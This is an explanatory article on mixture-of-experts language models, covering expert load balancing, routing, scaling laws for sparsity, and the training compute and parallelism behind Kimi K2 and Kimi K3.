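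The older remedy is an auxiliary loss. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures prediction error, and the developer adds a second term that grows when the load is uneven. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, give the common form:

auxiliary loss = α × (the sum of FᵢPᵢ over all experts)

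Fᵢ is the fraction of all choices in a batch of tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the expert's average share of the router's scores, and α sets the strength of the correction. With four equally used experts, every F and every P is 1/4, so the sum of the products FᵢPᵢ is 1/4. If one expert receives every choice and all of the score, the sum is 1. Training can't reduce Fᵢ directly because it is based on a count, which a tiny change in the router's parameters usually leaves unchanged. Training reduces Pᵢ instead, and does so most strongly for overused experts because their Fᵢ is larger.

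The drawback is that the router is now trained on two objectives that can conflict. The expert that would best predict the next token may already have too many tokens. Neitemeier and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. When they added an auxiliary loss to a version that already balanced its experts without one, average error over six benchmarks rose by about 4%, from 0.657 to 0.685 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The evidence is thin, though, because half of the increase came from a single programming benchmark and they trained each version only once.

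A weak auxiliary loss may do no harm. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, the best run with 512 experts set the loss's weight, α, to only 0.0001 and slightly outperformed the comparable dense model. Pushing harder for even use of the experts didn't improve prediction and often made it worse. The runs were tiny by current standards, at about a billion tokens each, but they suggest that perfectly even use is the wrong target for model quality.

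DeepSeek popularised a method that balances the load across experts without changing the loss. The layer adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score when it chooses the top k, but not when it calculates the weights. After each training step, the training program raises the bias of experts with below-average load by a small fixed amount γ and lowers the bias of those with above-average load by γ.

In the earlier example, a bias of 0.1 would raise expert C's score from 0.55 to 0.65, ahead of B's 0.6. The layer would then choose A and C. It would still calculate C's weight from the original 0.55, so the bias affects which experts the layer chooses but not how much each output counts.

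This method sends some tokens to an expert that the router scored lower. The developer also has to pick γ, and a small value corrects imbalances slowly while a large one overshoots. Even with a well-chosen γ, the biases never settle, because each one moves up or down by γ at each update, however close the load is to the average. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this contributed to unstable routing in their first attempts to train Trinity Large. They replaced the fixed step with one that shrinks as the load approaches the average, and they smoothed the changes over time. The final run had no sudden jumps in loss, but they had also made other changes to stabilise training, so it is unclear how much the new step helped.

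Moonshot AI calculates the biases for Kimi K3 directly instead of adjusting them in steps, a method it calls quantile balancing. If the work is shared evenly, each expert processes 16/896 of all tokens, or about 1.8%. For every token, the training program works out how large a bias an expert would have needed to be among the chosen sixteen. It then sets the expert's bias at the level that would have been enough for that share of the tokens. This removes the need to choose γ, which Moonshot AI describes as "a sensitive balancing hyperparameter", a setting the developer would otherwise have to tune.

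The calculation takes some bookkeeping because it needs figures from a whole batch of tokens, which is spread over many chips. Moonshot AI's program sorts the values into 1,000 bins per expert and combines only the counts, which gives an approximate answer. Neitemeier and colleagues get the exact answer from two rounds of counting with 256 bins each. Compared with a cruder method that averages separate results from each chip, theirs reduced the busiest expert's load from 1.92 to 1.74 times the average. They did not compare it with Moonshot AI's version.

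A single bias per expert can balance the load only on average. If a batch contains a long program and a long poem, each may overload different experts even if the total load is even. In the same experiments, the busiest expert within a small group of tokens still had more than six times the average load. Although DeepSeek's method is usually called "auxiliary-loss-free" balancing, DeepSeek-V3 and Trinity Large both keep a small auxiliary loss that evens out the load within each text.

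Developers could also force an exact balance with a method called Expert Choice, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the batch. Jiguo Li explains that large language models haven't adopted it because the choice depends on comparing all the tokens in a batch, and a model that is writing text produces its tokens one at a time.

### Dropped tokens and unstable training

Early large MoE models dropped tokens when an expert was overloaded. Each expert could take a fixed number of tokens per batch, somewhat more than an even share. With 1,000 tokens, ten experts and one expert per token, a developer might allow each expert 125 tokens. If the router sent 200 tokens to one expert, 75 would get no expert. In the formula above, only x would remain for those tokens, so they would leave the layer unchanged.

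Dropping tokens keeps the computation predictable, but how one token is processed then depends on which others are in the batch. Kimi K3 doesn't drop tokens, so every token gets all sixteen of its experts. An overloaded expert therefore slows the computation instead of reducing accuracy, because the other chips must wait for the busiest one.

Instability is harder to fix because it has several causes. One is that the router's raw scores can grow very large. Router z-loss, which Google researchers introduced with the ST-MoE model, penalises large scores. It does not balance the load. The test model mentioned earlier used only 28 of its 512 experts even though it had a router z-loss throughout.

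Balancing methods can destabilize other parts of the model. When Neitemeier and colleagues applied strong corrections to the router's scores, the values inside the attention layers became unstable. This happened with both the standard auxiliary loss and their own alternative, and capping the size of the correction solved it.

Another cause is the arithmetic inside the experts. An expert sends the token through two of its grids side by side and multiplies the results, so large values can quickly become enormous. The path through Kimi K3's routed experts also has several grid multiplications in a row. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI dealt with this by rescaling values at key points and using a function with a ceiling. As Li and colleagues write it, the function limits one factor to 4 and the other to 25, so the product can never exceed 100.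 Small values pass through almost as they would in an ordinary expert.

### From a few large experts to hundreds of small ones

Mixtures of experts predate the transformer. Jiguo Li traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues, in which a gating network combined the outputs of several small networks, the experts. Every expert processed every input, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google had the gate pick only the top few experts for each input. This let a model grow without needing much more computation per input, but it also introduced the balancing problems described above.

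Google then applied the method to transformers and spread the experts over many chips. GShard, a translation model, had more than 600 billion parameters, ran on 2,048 chips and used two experts per token. Switch Transformer, from 2021, used only one. This reduced the traffic between chips and simplified the program, but the model could no longer combine two experts' outputs for a token, so no second expert could compensate when the router chose poorly.

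Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023, had eight large experts in each layer and used two per token. Its routing method was not new. According to Jiguo Li, Mixtral was important because it took an ordinary MoE design from training to everyday use as an open-weight model. It has about 47 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion its full name, Mixtral 8x7B, suggests, because the eight experts share the same attention parameters.

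Having only a few large experts is wasteful. Each processes so many kinds of text that it has to learn the same basics as the others, and the router can combine them in only a few ways. DeepSeekMoE, which DeepSeek described in 2024, addressed both problems. It split each large expert into several small ones and activated proportionally more of them, which kept the total and active parameter counts the same. It also added shared experts, which process every token, so that the routed experts would need to store less of the common knowledge.

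The number of possible combinations shows how much finer the choice has become.

| Model | Year | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Sparsity | Possible combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-C | 2021 | 2,048 | 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 16 | 1.4 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 48 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
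| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 4 | 32 | 10.7 million |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 56 | 7 × 10³³ |

A model uses only a tiny part of these combinations, so the last column does not measure ability. It does show that a sparser model does not necessarily give its router more options. Switch-C is by far the sparsest model in the table, but its router has fewer options than any other model's except Mixtral's.

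Developers disagree about some of DeepSeek's choices. Alibaba dropped the shared experts from Qwen3-235B and relied on balancing the experts' workload over large batches, expecting common skills to develop among the routed experts. Arcee kept a shared expert in Trinity Large but made the routed experts coarser, because chips handle a few large multiplications more efficiently than many small ones.

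Small experts also create more traffic. In an ordinary MoE layer, every chosen expert receives the token's full list of numbers, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out, so traffic grows with the number of experts chosen. The experts usually sit on different chips, so this traffic takes up a lot of bandwidth between them. LatentMoE, which Elango and colleagues introduced in 2026, compresses the list before sending it. According to *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the router still uses the uncompressed list, so compression doesn't worsen its choice of experts.

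Compression also makes each expert smaller, so developers can add more experts without increasing their total size. *Youtu-VL 2.0*, a 2026 report on a model for text and images, describes halving the width at which the experts work, doubling their number from 128 to 256, and choosing 16 per token instead of 8. By the same arithmetic, Kimi K3's 896 experts have as many parameters as 448 full-width experts.

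The weakness of this design is that all the routed experts in a layer receive the same compressed list, so none of them can recover what the compression loses. The shared experts can avoid this loss because they work on the full list. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as Kimi K2, but it credits the gain to the new attention design, the experts and better training data together, so the figure doesn't show how much the latent experts contributed.

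### What the experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed about how much experts specialize by subject, as their name suggests, with one handling medicine and another programming. Some found experts that the router uses more often for certain subjects. Others found that routing depends mostly on the token, so a given word tends to go to the same experts whatever the text is about.

An expert consists of hundreds or thousands of neurons, each of which adds a small contribution to the output. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured these contributions in six open-weight MoE models while the models processed chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. For each subject, they picked out the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most.

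Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples on different subjects shared 15% to 24%, and chance alone would give about 6%. The neurons therefore clearly specialise by subject, but one expert typically contains neurons for several subjects.

Zhou and colleagues found that 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were important for only one subject. The router also sent those experts more tokens from the matching subject. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, their share of the tokens was 26 percentage points higher for their own subject than for others. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model, the difference was under 4 points.

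Both earlier findings could therefore be right. Experts do lean towards certain subjects, but each serves several, so a list of which expert processed which text looks muddled. Part of the overlap also comes from common words that appear in every subject, which fits the view that routing depends on the token.

Which neurons matter most depends on the format of the text as well as its subject. Multiple-choice questions and free writing on the same subject shared only about 35% of their most important neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A neuron that seems to be specific to medicine may therefore be partly specific to answering medical multiple-choice questions.

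The largest of the six models has 35 billion parameters, about one eightieth of Kimi K3's size, and none of them uses latent experts. Experts could be more specialised when each layer has 896 small ones, but nobody appears to have measured this at that scale.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the quarter of the neurons that contributed least across all the subjects, and the models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. Even with balanced routing, a fair share of the parameters in these models adds little to performance on the tasks tested.

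## Why more experts improve a model at the same computing cost

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models predict text better when they have more experts to choose from, even if each token gets no more computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that models with 384 experts per layer reached a given error with 41% less training compute than models with 64. The larger set of experts needs more memory because it holds six times as many parameters. Smaller studies suggest that the extra parameters help a model recall facts more than they help it reason.

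### What the comparison holds fixed

Training compute depends on active parameters and training tokens, so researchers can isolate the effect of adding experts by keeping both the same and changing only how many experts the router can choose from. They then compare the models' validation loss, their prediction error on text left out of the training data.

A drop in loss from 1.52 to 1.50 is hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert it into a difference in compute. They train each design at several compute budgets, plot loss against compute, and read off how much compute each design needs to reach the same loss. If one needs 2 units and the other needs 3, the first is 1.5 times as compute-efficient.

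Sparsity, the number of routed experts divided by the number chosen per token, also rises if a developer runs fewer experts for each token, but this can make the model worse. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model with 64 experts per layer, as many as would fit in one GPU's memory. Versions that used 2 experts per token had about 1.5 times lower latency than versions that used 8, but did worse on benchmarks, and the developers chose 8. The versions with 2 experts did less computation per token, so their lower quality isn't evidence against adding experts while keeping computation the same.

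### Scaling laws for sparse models

Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind gave the first thorough answer in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). They fitted this formula:

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

In the fitted formula, the loss L of a model with N active parameters is proportional to E^(b + c log N), where E is the number of experts per layer, with a correction that makes the benefit level off at the extremes. For one of the routing methods tested, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, using base-10 logarithms. With 100 million active parameters, the exponent is −0.036, so doubling the experts lowers the loss by about 2.5%. With a billion, it is −0.027, and the loss falls by only 1.9%. Because c is positive, the benefit keeps shrinking as the model grows, and it reaches zero in the fit at around 900 billion active parameters.

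That would have been bad news for very large sparse models, but the result depended on the data. Clark's team trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which is plenty for a small model and very little for a large one. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues (2024) let the number of tokens vary in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* and fitted a different formula:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

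Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and G is the granularity, the number of small experts that replace one full-sized expert. The other letters are fitted constants. More parameters and more data bring the loss closer to a floor, c, and finer experts shrink the part of the loss that depends on N. Under this formula, the advantage of sparse models over dense ones grows with scale. Krajewski's team estimated that a dense model needs 20 times the compute to match a sparse one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, and more than 40 times to match one trained with 10²⁵. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the models they trained. They also kept the ratio of stored to active expert parameters at 64, so their formula can't predict the effect of changing the sparsity.

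Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, made sparsity a variable of its own:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ)

S is the share of experts that stay idle for a token, so a sparsity of 48 corresponds to S = 0.979. The last two terms describe the effect of sparsity, and the final one lets that effect depend on the model's size. At every compute budget tested, as sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss. But the experiments held only compute fixed. A model with fewer active parameters needs less compute per token and can train on more tokens within the same budget, so part of this gain comes from the additional text.

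Changxin Tian and colleagues at Ant Group came closer to a figure that a developer can use. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), they trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured "efficiency leverage", the number of times more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss:

leverage = A^(α + β log G + γ(log G)²), where α = a + d log C

A is the share of experts active for each token, again with a correction at the extremes, and C is the training compute. The exponent is negative, so leverage grows as the active share shrinks. Leverage also grows with compute, the opposite of what Clark's team found. An intermediate granularity works best, since experts can be too coarse or too fine.

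Tian's team tested the formula on a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. A sparse model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters roughly matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which used about seven times as much compute. That ratio is much lower than Krajewski's 20 to 40 times, but it is probably more reliable because it comes from a direct comparison at a useful scale.

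Developers use these results. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, consulted Tian's formula when it designed a model with 519 billion total and 33 billion active parameters (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026). For its next model, the company first worked out how much computation 512 GPUs could do in about 70 days, then used scaling principles for MoE models to choose a design within that budget (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

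### Two thousand small models

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), the widest search so far, varied several design choices together. It trained more than 2,000 models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. At each active size, every model did the same computation per token, but the number of expert parameters stored ranged from 2 to 128 times the number used (a sparsity of 2 to 128).

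More experts lowered the loss at every size, and the loss was still falling at 128 experts. The team found no point where adding experts stopped helping, though they say one may exist beyond 128. Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, because five runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost identical losses.

Researchers tested whether the benefit of more experts comes from the extra parameters or from dividing the network into parts. They split an ordinary feed-forward network into 2, 4 or 8 pieces and ran all the pieces for every token, so the total and active parameter counts stayed the same. These models did worse than the undivided ones. Splitting therefore seems to help only when it lets the model have more parameters than it uses for each token.

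For a given amount of memory, Li and colleagues recommend adding experts and leaving their size nearly unchanged. The best expert size depended mostly on the number of active parameters. With 50 million active parameters, the best experts were a quarter to a half as large as a dense model's feed-forward part, and with 300 million they were an eighth as large or smaller. Tian's team recommended smaller experts and found shared experts useful. Li and colleagues found no benefit from shared experts and suspect the results differ because Tian's team changed the size and number of experts together.

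The largest of these runs used only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, since each model trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. Training Kimi K2 took nearly 300,000 times as much. The conflicting results on shared experts could easily be different at that scale, and both Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 use shared experts.

### Kimi K2's sparsity experiment

Moonshot AI ran its own tests before deciding on the design of Kimi K2. Every test model used 1 shared expert and 8 routed experts per token, with the routed experts chosen from a pool of 64, 128, 256, 384 or 512. Active parameters stayed constant, and the training budgets were around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. The company fitted a curve for each level of sparsity and compared the compute needed to reach a validation loss of 1.5.

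The last column of the table shows the size of a full model at each level. Each expert in Kimi K2 has 44 million parameters, and the model has 60 MoE layers, so adding one expert to every layer adds 2.6 billion parameters.

| Routed experts per layer | Sparsity | Compute for a loss of 1.5 | Total parameters in a model shaped like Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1.69 | 0.2 trillion |
| 128 | 16 | 1.39 | 0.4 trillion |
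| 256 | 32 | 1.15 | 0.7 trillion |
| 384 | 48 | 1 | 1.0 trillion |
| 512 | 64 | not published | 1.4 trillion |

Each doubling of the number of experts reduced the compute needed by a factor of roughly 1.2, with no clear decline in this factor within the range. However, each doubling adds more parameters than the last. Going from 64 to 128 experts would add about 170 billion parameters to a model shaped like Kimi K2, while going from 256 to 512 would add about 680 billion for a similar reduction in compute.

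Moonshot AI stopped at a sparsity of 48, even though it had trained test models at 64 and reported that higher sparsity consistently lowered the loss. If the trend continues, a sparsity of 64 would save about another 8% of the compute but add about 340 billion parameters, which explains fairly well why the developers stopped at 48. *Kimi K2* mentions the growing complexity of the infrastructure and describes 48 as a balance between performance and cost. DeepSeek-V3, whose design Moonshot AI started from, has a sparsity of 32.

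Moonshot AI gave up a little quality to reduce the computation needed to run Kimi K2. It gave the model 64 attention heads, which work in parallel, while DeepSeek-V3 has 128. In the company's tests, doubling the number of heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but on a text of 128,000 tokens it would have raised Kimi K2's computation by 83%. The company reasoned that the model already performed well at a sparsity of 48 and didn't need the extra heads.

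Kimi K2's final training run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thousands of times more than the test runs. Nobody has trained models of that size with both 64 and 384 experts, so the 41% saving is an extrapolation. Tian's results suggest the saving would be larger at full scale, while Clark's suggest it would be smaller. Clark's results are a weaker guide here because the experiments used a fixed supply of data.

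### What changed in Kimi K3

Neurohive attributes Kimi K3's higher sparsity, 56 compared with Kimi K2's 48, to its latent experts, which receive a compressed version of each token. Kimi K2 sends each token's 7,168 numbers to 8 experts, for a total of 57,344 numbers. Kimi K3 compresses each token to 3,584 numbers and sends them to 16 experts, which gives the same total. It therefore uses twice as many experts per token without increasing the traffic within each layer.

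The compression doesn't itself raise sparsity, because it lets a developer increase the number of experts and the number chosen per token in the same proportion, as *LatentMoE* (2026) describes. If Kimi K3's experts are counted as 448 full-width experts per layer, with 8 chosen per token, it has only a sixth more per layer than Kimi K2's 384.

Most of Kimi K3's additional parameters come from changes other than the number of experts. It has 92 MoE layers instead of 60, a factor of 1.53, and each expert has an inner width of 3,072 instead of 2,048, a factor of 1.5. Multiplied by the factor of 1.17 from the number of experts, these account for the 2.7-fold growth in routed parameters. The additional layers and wider experts also increase the computation per token, and partly explain why active parameters grew 3.2-fold.

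Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold gain in training efficiency for Kimi K3. According to Neurohive, this means that K3 reaches the same loss on held-out data as Kimi K2 with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. Higher sparsity is only one of the reasons Moonshot AI gives for the gain. Its model card also lists the new architecture, and the abstract of its technical report adds refined training and data.

Based on the trend in Kimi K2's experiments, raising sparsity from 48 to 56 should save compute by a factor of roughly 1.05, so nearly all of the 2.5-fold saving must have come from elsewhere. Possible sources include the new attention layers, better data and the finer choice that 16 small experts allow. Moonshot AI also retuned the batch size, learning rate, model shape and number of tokens per parameter. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, sees a general trend in the design towards more efficient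 inference, so Moonshot AI may have chosen some of the new parts more to reduce running costs than to lower the loss.

### Recall and reasoning

Validation loss is an average over every token of the test text, so two models with the same loss can be good at different things. Extra experts plausibly help a model recall facts more than they help it work through problems. A rarely needed fact can be stored in a few parameters that are not used for most tokens, so a model with more parameters can hold more facts. Working through a problem takes many operations on the same token, and extra experts don't add any when the number used per token stays the same.

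Samy Jelassi and colleagues tested this idea in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024). In one task, small models memorised made-up phone books, then had to give the number for a name. With active parameters held fixed, models with more experts memorised more entries. In another task, models had to find the shortest path through a network of points. Extra experts helped little, while a wider dense model did better. The team also proved, for simplified networks, that a dense network can solve some problems of this kind that no number of slightly narrower experts can solve. When trained on ordinary text, sparse models kept up with dense models of the same total size on factual questions but fell behind on mathematics.

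Taishi Nakamura and colleagues followed this up in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained families of models on 125 billion tokens each, varying the total parameters, the active parameters and the number of experts chosen. They tested recall with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. They tested reasoning with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSM-Plus, which contains altered versions of those problems.

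As total parameters grew, scores on the recall tasks kept improving, but scores on the mathematics problems levelled off and in some cases fell, even though the training loss was still improving. Among models with equal loss, those that did more computation per token did better on the mathematics problems. Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, whereas recall benefited from more parameters even with fewer tokens per parameter. Neither reinforcement learning after the main training nor extra computation when answering changed this pattern.

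Abnar's team had similarly found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser ones with the same training loss. In reading comprehension, the answer is in the text, so the model doesn't need to have stored it.

These results agree with one another, but all the models were small. A model with a few billion parameters gets many school mathematics problems wrong for reasons that may disappear at a larger size, and choosing a sensible continuation in HellaSwag takes more than recall. It is also unclear whether the figure of 20 tokens per parameter applies to models hundreds of times larger. Kimi K2 trained on about 15 tokens per parameter and was still among the strongest open-weight models at mathematics when it came out. It is safer to conclude only that, for the same amount of computation, more experts probably add more knowledge than reasoning ability. A developer who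 wants both has to increase active parameters as well, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

### Where the gain runs out

If each doubling of the number of experts cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, halving the compute takes about eleven times as many experts. For a model shaped like Kimi K2, that would mean more than 4,000 experts per layer and about 11 trillion parameters. Models can use even more experts than that. Jiguo Li describes a research design called PEER, which uses a fast search method to pick a few experts from more than a million tiny ones. But each doubling adds more memory than the one before and saves less compute in absolute terms.

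Experts also need enough training text. If tokens are routed evenly, each expert's share is the total number of training tokens divided by the sparsity. Kimi K2's experts each processed about 320 billion of its 15.5 trillion tokens. Meta's 1.1-trillion-parameter research model of 2021 had 512 experts per layer and used two per token, so each expert processed only a little over 1 billion of its 300 billion tokens. Many of that model's parameters were probably undertrained.

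*Slicing and Dicing* tests whether very small sparse models do poorly because of their size or because they have too little data. Sparse models with 10 million or 20 million active parameters, trained on very little text, did worse than dense ones in every configuration. When Li and colleagues gave the 10-million models 20 times as much data and the 20-million models 5 times as much, the results came close to those of the 50-million models, in which experts did help. High sparsity therefore suits developers with a great deal of text, and a fixed supply of text limits how much sparsity is useful.

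The scaling laws count arithmetic, but a training run also spends time moving tokens between the chips that hold the experts. In a standard design the chips mostly wait during these transfers, because each step needs the result of the one before. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model, built at the chip company AMD, with the connections between layers rearranged so that the chips can compute during the transfers, using slightly out-of-date inputs. This made training 12.7% faster, and in a shorter test run the average benchmark score was practically unchanged, at 50.38 compared with 50.33.

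Communication can take up a much larger share of the time when a model answers users. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) reports 192 simulations of Kimi K3 with different networks and ways of dividing the work. On average, communication accounted for 89.4% of the completion time. That average includes some badly suited set-ups, since completion times ranged from 0.23 to about 3.6 seconds. The simulations show that little of the time may depend on the arithmetic that sparsity saves, although they don't measure a real service.

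A delay as long as the one Liu and colleagues removed is large enough to affect the choice of sparsity. Raising sparsity from 32 to 48 reduced the compute Kimi K2 needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.15. If spreading the additional experts over more chips meant that training ran 13% fewer operations per second, the run would take just as long as before, and the developer would have 50% more expert parameters to store.

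## The computing, data and engineering of a trillion-parameter training run

Moonshot AI trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with about a twelfth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model less than half its size. Kimi K2 needed less arithmetic because it is sparse, but sparse models still need a lot of memory and constant communication between chips. Much of the engineering in such a run therefore goes into keeping the chips busy and the training stable.

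### Training compute

The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives the training compute of any model with a published token count:

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2: 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The three token counts are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference comes from the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which estimates the training compute of many open models, also uses the active parameter count for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Using Kimi K2's total parameter count would give 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 32 times the correct estimate.

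*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same figure as the rule for Meta's model, and Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is slightly higher than the rule's, at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The attention computation that the rule omits is probably no more than about a tenth of Kimi K2's total, because Moonshot AI trained the model almost entirely on passages of 4,096 tokens.

Sparsity doesn't explain all of the difference. Kimi K2 came out a year after the Llama model, and Moonshot AI had better training methods by then. The newest models also use more compute than Kimi K2. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, which took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times Kimi K2's compute but only a quarter of Llama's. Kimi K3 needs about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP for every trillion tokens. Training it on as many tokens as Kimi K2 would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training it on as many as V4-Pro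 would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵.

### From larger models to more text

Before 2022, developers spent extra compute mostly on making models larger, in line with the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens. Both had fewer than two training tokens per parameter.

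In DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla study, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 400 models and concluded instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, and outperformed it.

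*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes Kaplan's result to extrapolation from the early part of training runs, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. Pearce and Song put more weight on how Kaplan's team counted parameters, though both factors could have contributed.

The study's rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. The training compute C for a model with N parameters is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², so the best N is √(C/120). For Kimi K2's compute, this gives a dense model with about 160 billion parameters trained on 3.2 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI instead used a fifth as many active parameters and almost five times as many tokens.

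The rule becomes very uncertain at larger sizes. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, one of the study's methods gives 26.5 trillion tokens and 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while another gives 94 trillion tokens and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the lower compute figure is more than 50 times Kimi K2's.

The open models of 2023 followed the Chinchilla result. BLOOM was trained on about two tokens per parameter, and Llama 65B on 22. According to Epoch AI, Llama used only about 1.5 times as much compute as BLOOM, so Meta got a much better model mainly by training a smaller one on more tokens.

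Developers soon went well past 20 tokens per parameter, because the rule minimises only the compute used in training. Processing a token in use takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so once a dense model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, the two have taken equal compute. A developer that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 286 tokens per parameter for this kind of reason.

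Epoch AI found that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models grew about 3.1 times a year. But for MoE models, the trend depends on whether the ratio uses active or total parameters. The table shows both ratios for the record holders from BLOOM to DeepSeek V4-Pro, except Grok-1. *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists Grok-1's token count as undisclosed.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
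|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 0.37 trillion | 2 | 2 |
| Falcon-180B, 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 475 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | over 32 trillion | 20 | 650 |

Measured by total parameters, the ratio has hardly changed since Falcon-180B. Measured by active parameters, it has grown more than thirtyfold.

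Active parameters are the right count for describing how a developer divides its compute between model size and text, since compute depends on active parameters and tokens. They are misleading for judging whether a model has had enough text, and total parameters are the better count for that. Kimi K2's ratio of 475 tokens per active parameter doesn't mean that it saw 24 times as much text as it could use, because each expert learned only from the tokens routed to it. Chinchilla's figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, in which the two counts are the same, so it doesn't show which count to use for a mixture-of-experts model.

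Part of the growth rate Epoch AI reports therefore reflects the move to sparse models. Another part comes from training on more text, which also raised the ratio in dense models of similar size. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, was trained on 29 tokens per parameter, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released fourteen months later, was trained on 248.

Good text is limited, so Moonshot AI stretched its supply by having a language model rewrite some of it. The company split long documents into chunks, had the model rewrite each chunk in a new style with the surrounding context in view, and checked the result against the original. *Kimi K2* reports that an early version of the K2 model correctly answered 23.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA after ten passes over the original text, and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Moonshot AI still rewrote each large collection at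 most twice, and it lists invented facts among the risks of relying on such text.

### Spreading a model over hundreds of chips

No single chip can hold a trillion-parameter model during training. Moonshot AI stored each of Kimi K2's parameters in 2 bytes and used another 4 bytes to add up its gradient, the number that determines how training changes the parameter. That comes to about 6 terabytes, while an NVIDIA H800 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory.

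Moonshot AI divided Kimi K2 in two ways. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, and small batches of text pass through them as on an assembly line. Expert parallelism splits each layer's experts among several GPUs. With 16 pipeline stages and 16 GPUs per stage, one copy of the model occupied 256 GPUs, and each GPU held 24 of a layer's 384 experts. Moonshot AI could train on any multiple of 256 GPUs by adding copies that each worked on different text.

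Expert parallelism requires an "all-to-all" exchange between chips in every MoE layer. After the router chooses a token's experts, the chip holding the token sends the token's list of numbers to the chips that hold those experts. They process it and send back their results, which the first chip adds up. These exchanges can transfer nearly 14 megabytes per token across Kimi K2's 60 MoE layers, at 2 bytes per number, and the backward pass of training repeats them.

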